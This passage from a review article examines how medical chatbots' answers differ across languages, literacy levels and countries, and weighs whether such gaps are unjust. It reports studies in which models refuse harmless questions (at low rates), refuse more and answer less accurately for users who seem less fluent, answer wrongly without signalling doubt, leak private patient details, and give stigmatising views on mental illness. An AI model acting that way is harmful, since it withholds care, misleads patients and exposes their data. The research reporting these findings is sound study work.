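Five models answered every prompt. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for information loss, meaning missing explanations, thresholds, timelines, warning signs or next steps. A higher score is worse. Simple wording did not count against an answer unless medical substance was missing. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers calculated an index for each model:

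language index = information loss in Chinese − information loss in English

Both terms use formal, high-literacy wording, and a positive index means the Chinese answers lost more. The index was negative for four of the five models (−0.341 to −0.080) and positive only for Llama 3.3 (+0.113). A matching index for literacy, which compared low-literacy with high-literacy wording in formal English, was positive for all five models (+0.081 to +0.152).

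The table gives broader averages, from 720 matched pairs of prompts per model for each comparison, and they point the same way.

| Model | Average information loss | Chinese minus English | Low-literacy minus high-literacy wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | −0.18 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | −0.34 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
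| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Some answers left out information, but two medically trained annotators found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, and the models almost never avoided a question or filled an answer with disclaimers. The differences are also small on a five-point scale. Llama's answers left out more information than any other model's, and the gap between Llama and each of the other models was larger than the gaps between languages or wordings.

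The scores may overstate the advantage for Chinese. The judge's scores for information loss agreed well with human ones overall (a weighted kappa of 0.785), but the researchers did not report agreement for each language, so the judge may have scored Chinese answers more leniently. Some of the English questions also read like translations from Chinese, which may have made the English answers worse. One asks for the "applicable prerequisite criteria" for a ten-day observation period after a possible rabies exposure.

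The evidence for an effect of literacy has a weakness too, because plainer questions are sometimes vaguer. One formal question asks how to score the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. The most colloquial Chinese version asks how people can tell whether they are always worried, without naming the questionnaire. A model could reasonably give a less specific answer to that version. But people who have never heard of the GAD-7 cannot name it, so they would have the same problem in practice.

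To check the results from these artificial prompts, the researchers collected 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu (Rednote). Among ten combinations of model and language, those that lost more information on the artificial prompts also tended to lose more on the real posts, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.87. Ten combinations are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern does not seem to come only from how the researchers wrote the prompts.

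### The limits of an English advantage

These results suggest that people who ask in English do not always get the better answer. Accuracy tests usually favour English, if only slightly for the strongest models, but slightly less accurate answers can still contain more of the detail a patient needs. It is still unclear whether answers in Chinese contain more or less detail than answers in English. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol gave less practical help in Chinese in the hip study, whereas GPT-5.4 lost less information in Chinese in *MIRA*. The model versions, questions and scoring all differed, so neither result disproves the other.

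Plain wording had a more consistent effect than language. The loss from it was about the same in Chinese as in English, so the two effects can roughly be added. For GPT-5.4, the gain from Chinese (−0.34) was larger than the loss from plain wording (+0.16), so a Chinese speaker who used plain words would probably still get more information than an English speaker who used medical terms. For Llama, Chinese and plain wording both led to losses, so a Chinese speaker who used plain words would be worst off.

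People with limited English who switch to English in the hope of a better answer may describe their problem more simply and less precisely than they would in their first language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three leading models of the time were less accurate and truthful, and refused more often, when the user appeared to have weaker English or less education. Those models are old, and the tests were not specifically medical. *MIRA* did not include the mistakes that second-language writers make, so we don't know how much worse the answers they get from current models would be.

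Users could not reliably get more detail by reframing the question. Citing a medical authority slightly increased information loss in English (by 0.12) and barely changed it in Chinese. Opening with an assurance such as "I know you're not a doctor" also made the English answers slightly worse.

### A prompt that asks for the missing detail

Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's question. Its main rule was that the way users express themselves should change the language of an answer but not its medical substance. For less confident readers, the model had to use simpler words and go step by step, while keeping key facts, risks and next steps. It also had to explain why when it recommended seeing a doctor, and avoid standard disclaimers.

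The prompt reduced average information loss by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Llama improved by 0.06 points and GPT-5.4 by 0.03. DeepSeek, which had lost the least information without the prompt, got slightly worse, by 0.05 points, although its next steps became a little more concrete. Of DeepSeek's 4,320 answers, 892 lost more information with the prompt, 683 lost less and the rest did not change.

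A worse score does not always mean a less useful answer. When DeepSeek was asked how an allergic reaction causes hives, its answer with the prompt added danger signs and advice on when to seek emergency care, but dropped the explanation of how the reaction works and why antihistamines help. A person with hives might well prefer this version, although it answers the question less fully. Another answer, on osteoporosis, dropped the bone-density threshold for diagnosis, which is harder to justify.

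The reported improvements show that a developer can get more information into some models' answers with a few paragraphs of instructions. However, they are averages over all the prompts, so finding out whether the gap between plain and technical questions narrowed would require comparing the improvement for each kind of wording.

### Stigma and severity in mental health

Tone matters especially in mental health, where a cold or disapproving answer may discourage someone from seeking help. In a non-medical test, *I Understand How You Feel (2026)* found that two small models were generally polite and safe, but better at acknowledging feelings and showing warmth in English than in Japanese.

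*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) compared the attitudes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B expressed in English and Chinese. The models answered questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma, rating their agreement with statements such as "Depression is a sign of personal weakness". GPT-4o gave more stigmatising responses in Chinese on all seven measures. On the stigma of seeking help, for example, it averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Qwen's responses were more stigmatising in Chinese on six measures and equal on the seventh.

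Some of these questions ask what most people believe, so a higher score could be an accurate description of attitudes in China. But scores also rose on statements about the respondent's own views, where this explanation does not apply. The results are probably less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because the researchers put each statement to the models 100 times with a setting that minimises random variation, and many of the answers were probably near-copies. The pattern mostly held when they allowed more variation.

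The language of the prompt also affected practical judgements. GPT-4o recognised 46.6% of stigmatising conversations about a person with a mental illness in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen recognised 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. False alarms were about equally rare in both languages.

In a second task, the models read social media posts and rated the severity of the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. They were right less than half the time in either language. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen, the numbers were 46 and 17. On average, both models overestimated severity in both languages, but slightly less in Chinese, so the Chinese ratings were not worse in every respect. However, they fell furthest below the English ratings for moderate and severe cases, where underestimating severity is most dangerous.

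The size of this effect depends on the translation. Xu and Hu had translated English posts with software. When they used a different program, GPT-4o's counts moved closer together, to 24 and 15, while Qwen's remained far apart, at 33 and 10. Translated posts also cannot show how well the models understand people who express distress in ways more common in Chinese, such as through physical symptoms. A model that underestimates severity seems more likely to suggest rest when it should suggest urgent help, but Xu and Hu tested how the models rated posts, not what they advised.

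### Honesty, bias and privacy in 15 languages

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested a wider range of behaviour, including honesty, bias and the protection of private information. Their 18 tasks contain 28,800 items, divided equally among 15 languages. Most items are based on health pages that professionals had already translated. They tested 13 models, all now old and several very small. They class Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali as low-resource languages.

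To measure honesty, the researchers told the models not to answer if they were unsure, then measured how often they abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. Every model did worst in the low-resource languages. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini fell furthest, from 90.7% in the middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) to 24.5% in the low-resource group. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 90.7% to 84.0%. A Hausa speaker using Phi-4-mini would get more wrong answers with no sign of doubt, and might have no other source to check them against.

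Overcaution was much less of a problem. In the low-resource languages, no model refused more than 4.5% of harmless questions that contained alarming words (for example, asking how a drug kills cancer cells). The highest refusal rate in any language group was 11%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash in the middle group.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models generally perform worse in lower-resource languages, but their results on privacy are mixed. They gave models invented patient notes and asked questions that might draw out personal details. Alibaba's small Qwen-2-1.5B revealed such details in 49.9% of cases in high-resource languages and 79.4% in low-resource ones. Phi-4-mini revealed them less often in low-resource languages (43.0%) than in high-resource ones (58.4%). A lower rate does not necessarily mean better protection, because a model may reveal less in Somali, for example, if it understands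 the question less well.

The gender bias results are also hard to compare between languages. The researchers had models fill in a missing word in sentences about medical staff and counted how often they chose a gender-neutral term. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 56.5% of the time in high-resource languages, 83.7% in the middle group and 52.8% in low-resource languages. Bengali, in the middle group, has no separate words for "he" and "she", so grammar may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged many of the answers, and people checked only some of the languages.

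## When a different answer is an error and when it suits local care

If a chatbot gives a 47-year-old different advice about bowel cancer screening in English and Spanish, one answer may be wrong, or both may be right because countries start screening at different ages. Most tests of the language gap cannot tell these cases apart, since they score every language against one reference answer. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds two opposing views of what a model should do. On the consistency view, the same medical question should get the same answer in every language. On the adaptation view, answers may rightly differ with local guidelines, services and culture.

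### The case for the same answer everywhere

A paracetamol overdose damages the liver and crushing chest pain is an emergency, whatever language the patient speaks. Supporters of consistency argue that correct answers rest on scientific evidence, which does not change with the language of the question. If a model gives a warning in English but omits it in Hindi, the Hindi speaker misses a warning they needed just as much. Jin and colleagues, who ran the early test in four languages, treated such differences as a danger to patients for this reason.

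Consistency also protects people from a model's assumptions about them. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, took 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and added cultural details that a clinician confirmed did not change the right answers. Some details described the patient, such as a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city, and others described the setting, such as symptoms that started during evening prayer at a mosque. When both kinds were added, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 86.4%, and that of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.7% to 86.9%.

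For GPT-5.2, culture probably explains only part of the drop. Adding a neutral sentence about the patient showing identification at registration lowered its score by two points. When it had to give a short explanation before answering, its loss fell from 6.2 points to 2.7, while DeepSeek's stayed above five. The experiment varied the patient's background, not the language of the question. But a question in Arabic may give a model much the same hint about who is asking, so a model that reacts to the mention of a mosque could react to the language too.

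### The case for answers that differ

Doctors in different countries arrive at different guidelines from the same studies. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Guidelines in the United States and German-speaking countries both aim to find patients with a high risk of fractures. American doctors combine a bone density scan with FRAX, a calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, age, sex and about 50 other facts. A woman could therefore qualify for treatment under one method but not the other. A chatbot that explained FRAX to a patient in Vienna would describe a real method, but perhaps not the one her doctor will use.

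The differences are easier to see in bowel cancer screening. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* (Nakajima, Saito and Nishikawa, 2026) compares the latest guidelines in the G7 countries. A stool test looks for hidden blood, a colonoscopy examines the whole large bowel with a camera, and a sigmoidoscopy examines only the lower part.

| Country | Recommended test | How often | Ages |
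|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Stool test, or sigmoidoscopy | 2 years, or 10 years | 50–74 |
| France | Stool test | 2 years | 50–74 |
| Germany | Colonoscopy, sigmoidoscopy or stool test | 10, 5 or 1–2 years | Over 50 |
| Italy | Stool test, or sigmoidoscopy | 2 years, or once | 50–69, or 55–64 |
| Japan | Stool test | 1–2 years | 40–74 |
| United Kingdom | Stool test | 2 years | 51–65 (50–74 with more capacity) |
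| United States | Choice of several | 1–10 years, depending on the test | 45–75 |

The American panel lowered its starting age from 50 to 45 after a modelling study estimated that this would add 22 to 27 years of life for every 1,000 people. Japan's starting age matches a national programme that already existed. The British age range is narrow because hospitals cannot do enough colonoscopies for everyone who would test positive if it were wider. An answer that gave British users the American ages would lead people to ask for a test that the health service does not offer at their age.

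Laws, prices, food and ideas about illness also vary. Bui and colleagues describe workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals discussed health chatbots. The researchers who ran them concluded that a culturally appropriate chatbot must account for money, geography, transport and families that make medical decisions together. Even a perfect translation of a model's English answer could leave out all of these factors.

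### One language, several health systems

Even if answers should vary with local care, the language of a question is a poor guide to where the person lives. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. It may also come from someone in Chicago, since most American adults with limited English speak Spanish.

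Suppose a woman in Chicago and a man in Madrid, both aged 47 with no symptoms and no family history of bowel cancer, each ask in Spanish whether they need a screening test. The woman does, because American guidance starts at 45. She needs that guidance in Spanish, along with the choice of tests and a way to get one cheaply if she has no insurance. The man can probably wait. *Advances in colorectal cancer screening and detection* reports that the main European society of cancer specialists and the guidelines in Argentina both recommend screening from 50 to 75. A good answer would also tell him how to check when his regional programme will invite him.

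The man in Oaxaca is the hardest to advise. *Advances in colorectal cancer screening and detection* notes that guidelines are limited in low- and middle-income countries, and a colonoscopy may require a long journey. A model should look for Mexican guidance and say so if it finds none. It could then explain that other countries start screening at 45 or 50, and suggest that he ask his nearest clinic whether it offers a stool test, which does not require a specialist. Presenting the American rule as Mexican would be an error, even though the test might help him.

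All three should hear that blood in the stool or unexplained weight loss is a reason to see a doctor now, at any age, and that having a parent or sibling with bowel cancer can mean starting screening earlier.

A model that has only the Spanish text can say that the starting age depends on the country, give the two or three most likely ages, and ask where the person lives. It should not guess which of the three it is answering. Some chatbots can estimate a user's location, but that gives the wrong country when a daughter in Chicago asks on behalf of her mother in Oaxaca.

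### Models that sound local

Telling a model where the patient lives does not ensure that its advice suits local care. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases. They built each pair around a point on which the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, disagree. Although the models were told the region for each case, they followed the edition for the patient's region 11.1 percentage points more often for the American cases than for the international ones.

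In some international cases, the models used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance or Hartmann's solution for a common intravenous fluid, but applied thresholds more typical of American practice. A British reader might trust such an answer more than an obviously American one, because the vocabulary makes the advice seem British.

When the researchers gave the models the correct edition to read, scores on the international cases rose by 18.9 points, but only to 77.0%. Lack of local knowledge therefore explains much of the problem, but not all. The cases concentrate on points of disagreement, so the gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary medical questions. One of the seven models tested, a Gemini model, also wrote these cases and graded the answers. Physicians agreed with the grader on 89% of a separate set of 200 cases, but that set did not test regional differences.

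Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) varied both place and language in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*. In April 2025, researchers in Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy and Romania gave ChatGPT-4.5 the same 54 cases about bowel cancer screening and follow-up, and compared the answers with practice in their own countries.

| Country | Language | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
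| Canada | English | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | English | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Italy | English | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Italy | Italian | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Romania | English | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| Romania | Romanian | 22 | 32 | 0 |

Changing the language made almost no difference, but the number of fully correct answers differed by as many as 12 between countries. Comparing only the Romanian answers with the English ones would have shown no gap, even though most answers in both languages fell short of Romanian practice in some way. The countries are not strictly comparable, because Italy and Romania have no detailed national guidelines for some of the cases. Two local surgeons judged the answers there, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than a written guideline. Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but also no incorrect ones, so it is not clear that ChatGPT performed worst there.

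### Indian answers and American scoring rules

A chatbot designed for one place can score poorly on a test designed for another. Dey and colleagues (*Beyond the Rubric*, 2025) studied Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation built to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in a poor community in Mumbai. They gave it 330 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, which scores answers against doctors' criteria. HealthBench's automatic grader gave consistently low scores to the 244 questions it answered, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

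Two reviewers who knew the community looked for reasons and described seven cases. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, Myna Bolo replied that India does not prohibit it and suggested a shawl for privacy. It lost marks for not mentioning American law and differences between countries. When asked what it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, it explained that Indian government hospitals do this for free and gave pharmacy prices in rupees, but the scoring rule required the answer to cover American insurance and give prices in dollars.

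In HealthBench, the chatbot was not told that these women were in India. Rewarding answers that mention differences between countries is reasonable for a general chatbot with users everywhere, but it makes no sense for a service that only women in Mumbai use. HealthBench's questions are mostly in English, and the study looked at English answers, so here too the mismatch was mainly about place, not language. Hisada and colleagues found a similar problem in Japan, where adapting HealthBench's criteria to Japanese practice changed some of the verdicts.

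Some of the seven cases concern tact. A woman whose period was two weeks late asked whether this was normal. Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", because asking directly about sex can offend where people disapprove of sex before marriage. The grader gave no marks because the rule required the answer to explicitly recommend a test if she was sexually active. Most readers would do the same thing after reading either phrasing, but a teenager who does not know how pregnancy happens might need the blunter one.

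In another case, the low score seems at least partly deserved. A 28-year-old who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day, could not sleep and did not know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor. She asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. HealthBench's rule called for examples of antidepressants, including two newer drugs. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs that Indian women cannot get without seeing a doctor. But wherever she lived, she also needed to know that depression after childbirth is treatable, how to reach a doctor, and that she should get help at once if she had thoughts of harming herself or the baby. The home remedies were a poor substitute for this information.

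Dey and colleagues do not report how many of the 244 answers lost marks for cultural reasons and how many were simply weak. Their reviewers were also co-authors, working with the foundation that runs the chatbot. The seven cases show that good answers can lose marks because of American assumptions, but not how much of the low score those assumptions explain.

### Herbal medicine and harmful advice

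The two views conflict most sharply over traditional medicine. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models neglect remedies many Africans use. They collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten countries, keeping only those for which they found published evidence of results comparable to a standard drug. They then gave three small medical models a sentence about a patient to complete with either the herb or the drug. When given no examples or special instructions, the models chose the drug in roughly 73% to 80% of cases.

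Another of their tests shows that a model's adaptation can be shallow. It asked five medical models to pick a traditional plant for a patient in a named African country, from a list of two herbs and two drugs. One of them, BioMistral-7B, nearly always chose a herb, but it picked the right one 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%. The wording led it to choose a plant, but its choice between the two herbs was close to chance.

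*Africa Health Check* opens with an example about malaria in Nigeria, contrasting a medically accurate but generic answer with a culturally adapted one that mentions bitter leaf. *Awareness, knowledge and belief regarding bitter leaf use* describes the plant as widespread in Nigeria as both a food and a medicine. Nimo and colleagues prefer the adapted answer. However, *Role of the European Pharmacist* explains that the recommended treatment for malaria is a drug combination that includes an artemisinin derivative. Malaria can kill within days, so an answer that leads someone to try bitter leaf first could be fatal. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal effectiveness may not always hold, and they have no data on patient outcomes.

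Even a plant that contains the right drug may be unsafe as a treatment. The malaria drug artemisinin comes from *Artemisia annua*, which some people drink as a tea against the disease. According to *A review of efficacy and safety of Ugandan anti-malarial plants*, the World Health Organization rejected the use of the plant in any form in 2012. In two trials, the infection had come back in some patients, and the low dose in the tea could help drug-resistant parasites spread. Supporters of the tea reply that clinics in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo often run out of the standard drugs. *Public Health Perspectives on Integrating Artemisia annua Tea for Uncomplicated Malaria Treatment* also cites laboratory evidence that other compounds in the plant strengthen its effect and slow resistance.

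The shortages justify adapting the advice, but not presenting the tea as equal to the drugs. A chatbot could tell someone with a fever in Kinshasa to get a malaria test and the combination drugs today, and suggest where to try if the nearest clinic has none. It could add, without scorn, that herbal tea should not replace or delay the drugs. Bui and colleagues warn that people could justify harmful answers as adaptation, and in the case of malaria they could easily do so with good intentions.

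### What professionals prefer

Few researchers had asked doctors or other specialists which approach they favoured, so Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people who worked in medicine, language technology or anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States. They told respondents that automated systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then asked which of two opinions they leaned towards. The first was that language should make no difference, because answers should depend only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that answers should follow the medical practice of the culture the language belongs to, because language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing.

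The researchers also asked 11 openly available models the question, telling each to answer as a member of a given profession in a given country.

| Profession | People surveyed | People choosing consistency | Models choosing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% | 16.2% |

(The percentages for people are averages of the three countries.) Anthropologists clearly favoured adaptation in all three countries. Among medical workers, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German result differed significantly from an even split, and it also differed significantly from the American one. Language technologists showed no significant preference in any single country, but 61% of the 121 chose consistency, which is more than chance would usually produce,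 so as a group they probably lean slightly towards it.

The models predicted the anthropologists fairly well but greatly overestimated support for consistency in the other two professions. They also ranked the countries in the wrong order. With English prompts, models playing an American medical worker chose consistency in 96% of runs, compared with 81% for a German one. A company that used models to learn what American clinicians want would have been badly misled.

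Bui and colleagues suggest that Americans are more aware of cultural differences in medicine, and found that American medical papers deal with culture more often than Spanish or German ones. But the medical workers were not all doctors. Of the 53 Americans, 35 gave a bachelor's degree, vocational training or high school as their highest qualification, while 41 of the 57 Spaniards had a master's degree or a doctorate. Some of the differences between countries in the human results could therefore reflect differences between nurses, technicians, students and physicians.

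The forced choice is a bigger limitation. Someone who thinks a Spanish speaker in Chicago should get American advice fully agrees with neither option, because the first ignores local practice and the second ties it to the language. People could write in another answer, which the researchers assigned to one of the two sides where possible. Of the 44 people who left a relevant comment, 13 wanted to keep the medical content the same but adapt how the model communicates it, and eight pointed out that language and culture differ. The survey also covered only three rich countries and did not include patients. It cannot show what patients in India or Mexico would want, or which approach would leave them healthier. Bui and colleagues found no study that had measured this.

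### Sorting the parts of an answer

Most answers contain some statements that should be the same everywhere and others that should change, and much of the disagreement comes from judging them together. To sort them, one can imagine the same person asking again in another language, then from another country, then with different preferences. If only the language has changed, the medical content should stay the same.

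| Part of the answer | What should decide it |
|---|---|
| How a disease or drug works, what dose is toxic, which symptoms are an emergency | The evidence, which is the same everywhere |
| Screening ages, available drugs and their brand names, prices, laws, emergency numbers, where to go | The place where the person will get care |
| Length, tone, how directly to discuss sex or death, which of several safe options to take | The reader's wishes |

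Some statements belong in two rows of the table. Bergamaschi and colleagues used software to look for differences between the American and international editions, including differences in dosing limits. A drug's toxic dose does not depend on the country, but its official maximum dose may. If the user's country is unclear, it is safer for a model to give the lower maximum for an over-the-counter painkiller and tell the user to check the packet.

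Local rules may also reflect a shortage, as the British screening ages do. A 70-year-old in Leeds who asks about screening should learn what the health service offers, which helps them decide what to do next. They should also learn that the experts would have included people up to 74 if hospitals had more capacity, so that they can ask a doctor about other options. An answer that gave only the local rule would make a limit on resources look like a medical fact.

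People do not always agree on whether a difference is an error or suits local care. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for conflicts between the English and Spanish documents behind Rosie, a chatbot about maternal and infant health. Some conflicts were clearly errors. For example, one passage described moderate drinking while breastfeeding as harmless, while another stated that no amount of alcohol in breast milk is safe. In a less clear case, one answer said that all newborns must have a heart screening test, and another said that California only requires health workers to offer it. The people who checked the results called this a contradiction, but the researchers point out that the answers can both be right in different states. Software can find such conflicts, but someone who knows the local rules has to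 decide whether they are errors.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks in Hindi one of the HealthBench questions that Myna Bolo answered, "Which fish are ok to eat when expecting?" Mercury can harm a baby's developing brain, and large predatory fish such as shark and swordfish contain the most of it, wherever people catch them. She should also cook fish thoroughly. If the Hindi answer leaves out any of this and the English one includes it, the Hindi answer is worse.

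Which safer fish to recommend depends on where she shops. Myna Bolo recommended rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in India, and HealthBench's grader marked it down for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States. The chatbot's list was better for a woman in Mumbai, but the American list would be more useful to a Hindi speaker in New Jersey, so a model should not recommend rohu just because the question is in Hindi. The scoring rule's request for fish to avoid was reasonable, since the answer, as Dey and colleagues summarise it, named only fish to eat.

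The rest of the advice depends on what she wants. If she is vegetarian, she may want to know which other foods supply the same nutrients. If she is short of money, she may want the cheapest safe fish, and if she reads with difficulty, the names of three safe fish and one warning may be enough. Even without these details, a model's answer can include a warning against large predatory fish, a few safer kinds and a question about where she lives.

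## When a language gap is unfair

Some people get worse medical information than others because of the language they use, even after allowing for differences that suit local care. Calling this "bias" can mean that there is a measurable pattern, that a group of people is treated worse, or that something is morally wrong, and evidence of one is not always evidence of another.

### What "bias" can mean

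In the statistical sense, a model is biased if it consistently does worse in one language than in others, by more than chance would explain. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) similarly defines "linguistic fairness" as equal performance across languages. Calling a model biased in this sense is not a moral judgement. For example, four of the five models in *MIRA* left out more information in English than in Chinese, which is a bias against English, but few people would call it an injustice.

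A language is not a social group, so a gap between languages does not by itself show that a group of people is treated worse. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) distinguish a language, with its own grammar and stock of data, from the people who use technology in it. They argue that what matters for those people is how useful the technology is, which test scores do not measure. A doctor in Durban who speaks Zulu and English can avoid the Zulu gap by asking in English, but her mother, who speaks only Zulu, cannot. People can also get worse treatment within one language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models were less accurate when a user's English seemed weak.

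To call a gap morally wrong is to add that somebody should have prevented it or should now reduce it. That takes an argument about what people owe each other. (Whether the gap is also unlawful discrimination depends on each country's laws.)

### Testing a language gap against the definition of inequity

Most discussions of fairness in health start from a definition that the British researcher Margaret Whitehead set out for the World Health Organization (WHO) and in *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (1992). She defined health inequities as differences in health that are unnecessary and avoidable, and also unfair and unjust. The WHO's own definition, which *Measuring health equity in the ASEAN region* quotes, is similar: health is equitable when no gaps remain between groups that are unfair and that someone could prevent or put right.

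The definition covers differences in health, but studies of the language gap measure the quality of answers. Nobody has yet shown that poor answers in Zulu lead to more illness among Zulu speakers. Whitehead and Dahlgren's *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health* (2006) treats fairness in health care as a separate goal, which requires equal geographic, economic and cultural access for people in equal need. It lists language barriers among the obstacles to cultural access. On that view, a gap in medical advice can be unfair even if nobody has shown that it makes people ill.

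Much of the gap is technically avoidable. In *HealMed*, o4-mini got more than twice as many Zulu questions right as Qwen3-32B, which came out in the same month. For Dzongkha, which has almost no text online, a large gap may still be unavoidable. Whether a gap is avoidable can change over time. Norheim and Asada (2009), in *The ideal of equal health revisited*, point out that early deaths from AIDS were not unfair in the first years of the epidemic, when no one could prevent or treat the disease. Once societies could do both, such deaths became a matter of justice. Similarly, a language gap that no developer could have closed in 2023 may be unfair in 2026 if developers can close it by then.

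Whether a language gap is unfair also depends on who could avoid it. *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses* reports the objection that "avoidable" can refer to technical, financial or moral limits and leaves open who should act. A rural clinic that runs a free model on an old computer can do little to improve the model's Zulu, but the company that trained the model could have improved it.

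Norheim and Asada read "avoidable" and "unnecessary" together, to mean anything a society could do something about. But a gap might be avoidable and still necessary if closing it meant giving up something more important. Choudhury and Deshpande cite evidence that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its average performance, and that the languages with the most data lose slightly when a model trains on many others. Keeping a model good in English could therefore require leaving it poor in Zulu. The *HealMed* results show little sign of this trade-off among current models, since o4-mini also beat Qwen3-32B in English, by almost six points.

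The remaining condition, injustice, is the hardest to test. Whitehead and Dahlgren look for differences that are systematic, socially produced and widely considered unfair. The language gap is systematic, since Zulu scores are low in model after model, and socially produced, since companies, governments and publishers decided which languages to invest in. Whitehead and Dahlgren consider all systematic health differences between socioeconomic groups within a European country unfair, so they see no need to sort the fair ones from the unfair. Norheim and Asada object that this leaves the definition without a link to any theory of justice. Someone who doubts that a gap between two languages is unjust needs to be given a reason why it is, and several have been proposed.

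### Arguments that the gap is unjust

The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that if society owes everyone a fair share of opportunity, it also owes them health care, because illness can prevent much of what a person could otherwise do, such as work, study or raise children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* lists language among the barriers to care that societies must then address as a matter of justice. If a model warns an English speaker about a dangerous symptom but doesn't warn a Zulu speaker, the Zulu speaker has less protection for the same opportunities.

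This argument assumes that care makes health more equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008) notes that critics have challenged that assumption. In a long study of British civil servants, all of whom had free health care, death rates still rose with each step down in rank. There is even less evidence that chatbot advice improves health. It is also debatable whether a company's general chatbot is part of the care that society owes, though it clearly is if a health service adopts it to answer patients' questions.

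Derek Parfit, another philosopher, held that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Norheim and Asada discuss this priority view as an alternative to strict equality. Applying it to chatbots requires a second premise, that people who use low-resource languages tend to have less access to care. In RMIT Vietnam's *Research reveals AI's double-edged impact on health information*, the university's Arthur Tang says that regions with such languages tend to be poorer. Whitehead and Dahlgren describe a similar pattern in medicine, the "inverse care law", which Julian Tudor Hart proposed in 1971 after seeing that Welsh mining towns with the most illness had the worst health services. If both premises hold, improving answers in Swahili should take priority over equally large improvements in English.

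The second premise is only true on average. Icelandic has few speakers and little text online, but Icelanders have good hospitals. An uninsured English speaker in rural Mississippi may have no doctor. Under the priority view, people with little access to care should therefore come first, whatever language they speak, and language is only a rough guide to who they are.

In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the premises that language shapes people's opportunities, that fairness requires equitable access across languages, and that supporting many languages achieves this better than expecting everyone to use English or a dominant national language. They also took 442 medical exam questions in English and Chinese, had GPT-4o translate them into four other languages, and tested four models on them. Compared with the original questions,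 average accuracy fell by 10.3% in Arabic, 7.2% in Bengali, 4.6% in Hindi and 0.7% in Portuguese.

The test is weaker than the moral argument. Han and colleagues accept that translation errors may have widened the gaps, and one of the four models was the long-outdated GPT-3.5. They attribute the gaps to scarce data and distance from the languages that models handle best, but the loss in Arabic was more than twice the loss in Hindi, even though the large text collection they use as a guide has about three times as much Arabic. The moral argument does not depend on these numbers. If it is sound, even a bilingual person has some complaint about a health service that works properly only in English, because the effort of switching always falls on the same people.

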